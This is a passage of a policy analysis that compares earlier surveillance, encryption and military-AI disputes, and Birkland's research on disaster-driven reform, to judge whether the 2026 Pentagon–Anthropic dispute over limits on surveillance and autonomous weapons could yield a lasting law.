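| Snowden disclosures, 2013–15 | Bulk collection of Americans' phone records | Technology companies, trade bodies and civil-liberties groups | Only targeted demands for records | Statute | Nearly five years for Section 215, which then expired; no expiry date for the other bans |
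| Apple and the FBI, 2016 | An order to write software for unlocking an iPhone | Apple, its competitors and civil-liberties groups | No duty to weaken a product's security | Order withdrawn, with no statute or appeal ruling | The legal question remained open |
| Project Maven, 2018 | AI analysis of drone footage | Google employees, against their managers | No AI for weapons or abusive surveillance | Contract not renewed, and a company pledge | Nearly seven years |

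Duration alone is a poor measure of success. Google's pledge lasted longer than the USA FREEDOM Act's limit on Section 215, but it lasted because Google chose to keep it. While the limit was in force, officials had to obey it whichever phone company held the records, and only Congress could repeal it.

It also mattered whether the disputed policy was already in place. Clipper's opponents and Apple's supporters were resisting something new, so they succeeded once the government gave up and did not need a statute. The critics of bulk collection wanted to stop an existing programme, which would have continued if Congress and the courts had done nothing. Jim Dempsey, a privacy advocate who worked on the encryption debate, made a similar point to Jarvis and Martin. He said inertia favoured the government in the 1990s, when limits on encryption were already in place, but now favours industry.

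The status quo favored Anthropic at the start of 2026, because its contract already contained both limits. That changed when the Pentagon replaced the company with suppliers that had accepted "lawful use" terms. Supporters of the limits now have to change existing arrangements, so their task resembles that of bulk collection's critics more than that of Clipper's opponents.

### Why some disasters changed policy

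In *After Disaster*, Birkland studied a related question with a much larger set of events. He found that earthquakes did more than hurricanes to make Congress consider how to prevent future harm, even though hurricanes strike more often and regularly cause enormous losses. Damage alone therefore does not appear to explain reform.

Lecture slides on his work, published by MIT OpenCourseWare, compare what witnesses discussed at congressional hearings. At hearings about a particular earthquake, witnesses talked mainly about relief for the victims. At other earthquake hearings, they talked mainly about a national programme to reduce earthquake hazards. At hurricane hearings, they concentrated on relief whether or not the hearing was about a particular hurricane.

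Birkland's explanation is that an organised community of scientists and engineers wanted specific earthquake policies, such as better research and safer buildings. They kept working on the problem between disasters and could offer a proposal when the next earthquake happened. Birkland writes in *Lessons of Disaster* that these professionals understand the danger to places outside California much better than the public does. No comparable group pressed for measures to prevent hurricane damage in the period he first studied, so Congress mostly paid for the damage.

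Oil spills fit the same explanation, because Congress could draw on existing liability proposals when it acted after the Exxon Valdez spill. Nuclear power is less encouraging for reformers, because the industry and its opponents were both well organised and drew opposite conclusions from Three Mile Island. An organised community may therefore fail if another is organised against it.

The distinction between relief and prevention also applies to the Pentagon dispute. Protecting Anthropic from the blacklisting is relief for the immediate victim, while restricting surveillance and autonomous weapons is prevention, because it would reduce the risk of later harm to other people. Most of the legal briefs concentrated on relief. The Senate bills dealt mainly with prevention, and in that respect went further than the hurricane hearings Birkland studied usually did.

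His theory would also predict more progress on surveillance than on weapons, because civil-liberties groups already had a bill against government purchases of personal data. Campaigners against autonomous weapons were organised too, but many wanted a ban that neither Anthropic nor most senators would support. Yet the Senate committee's text was more detailed on weapons. One likely reason is that much of the language came from the Pentagon's own directive. The advantage of having a proposal ready therefore went partly to the department Congress wanted to restrain.

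### Conditions for a lasting rule

The USA FREEDOM Act had several advantages that the other cases lacked, four of which could plausibly help a campaign produce a lasting rule.

A precise demand is easier to turn into law. "End bulk collection" described a particular practice, and legislators could turn it into a requirement to name a person, account or device. Google employees' wish to keep the company out of the business of war was also clear, but Congress could hardly write it into law. A precise demand also makes it easier to see when a compromise has given up the main point.

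An expiring law or another deadline can also help, because legislators who want to keep a power must then negotiate with those who want to limit it. The encryption clause in the 1994 wiretap law suggests that a bill the government badly wants can have the same effect without a deadline.

The campaign must also seek a statute. This is partly true by definition, since a company's promise cannot bind other companies. But campaigners also choose what to seek. Google's employees won the pledge they could get from their employer, and Apple's supporters were trying to defeat a court order, neither of which required Congress to act.

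Finally, allies in both parties make it easier to pass a law and harder for the next majority to repeal it. The 2015 Act passed with large majorities in both chambers, and the administration accepted it. Support from both parties can also work against a safeguard, as the 2016 draft bill on decryption showed.

Four famous cases are a weak basis for general rules, especially when only one produced the relevant statute. Any feature found only in that case can look like a cause. The selection is also biased, because people remember large coalitions and dramatic victories. Suppose there had been 50 disputes of this kind and five had led to a law. If people remembered four successes but only three of the 45 failures, laws would seem to follow 57 per cent of disputes instead of 10 per cent. The true numbers are unknown, and nobody has compiled a full list of disputes in which a coalition failed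 or never formed.

An event in June 2026 shows how easily these conditions can fall short. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets agencies collect foreigners' communications without a warrant, including messages Americans send them, was due to expire on June 12. According to the privacy group EPIC, senators from both parties had introduced bills to renew it with major reforms. Reformers therefore had an expiry date, specific legislative proposals and allies in both parties.

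Michigan Public (2026) reported that negotiators seemed to be moving towards a three-year renewal with moderate reforms but no warrant requirement. President Trump then nominated Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's perceived enemies, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats refused to renew the law while Pulte was the president's choice. The House rejected a three-week extension by 218 votes to 198, with 19 Republicans joining nearly every Democrat in opposing it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Congress misses deadline to pass extension of key spy program*. The law lapsed, and none of the reforms were enacted.

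The lapse also put less pressure on the government than the one in 2015. In March, a surveillance court had certified the programme for another year, so officials expected it to continue for months, Newsday reported. A deadline gives reformers much less influence if the government can keep using the power afterwards. When the renewal failed, campaigners who wanted to stop agencies from buying Americans' data also lost a chance to attach that rule to a bill the government needed.

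The Pentagon dispute only partly met some of the four conditions. The demand was precise on bought data but less precise on weapons, where most of the Senate proposals used a looser standard than Anthropic's. Supporters did seek a statute.

The annual defence bill set a weaker deadline than the one in 2015, when the defenders of surveillance stood to lose a power. Both parties want the bill to pass, but if it fails, the Pentagon could keep using its suppliers' AI models under its existing contracts and directive. Failure in 2026 would mostly hurt those who wanted new limits.

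There was some support from both parties, but it was weak, since Republicans on the Senate committee had accepted only the milder safeguards. The Obama administration had backed the USA FREEDOM Act, but the Trump administration was moving policy in the opposite direction.

The commercial incentives were also less favourable. In the 1990s companies feared that they would lose foreign customers if they accepted the government's plan, so they shared privacy groups' interest in opposing it. In 2026 a supplier could lose military sales by refusing. If Jarvis and Martin are right that industry's concern about sales defeated key escrow, this is a serious disadvantage for supporters of the two limits.
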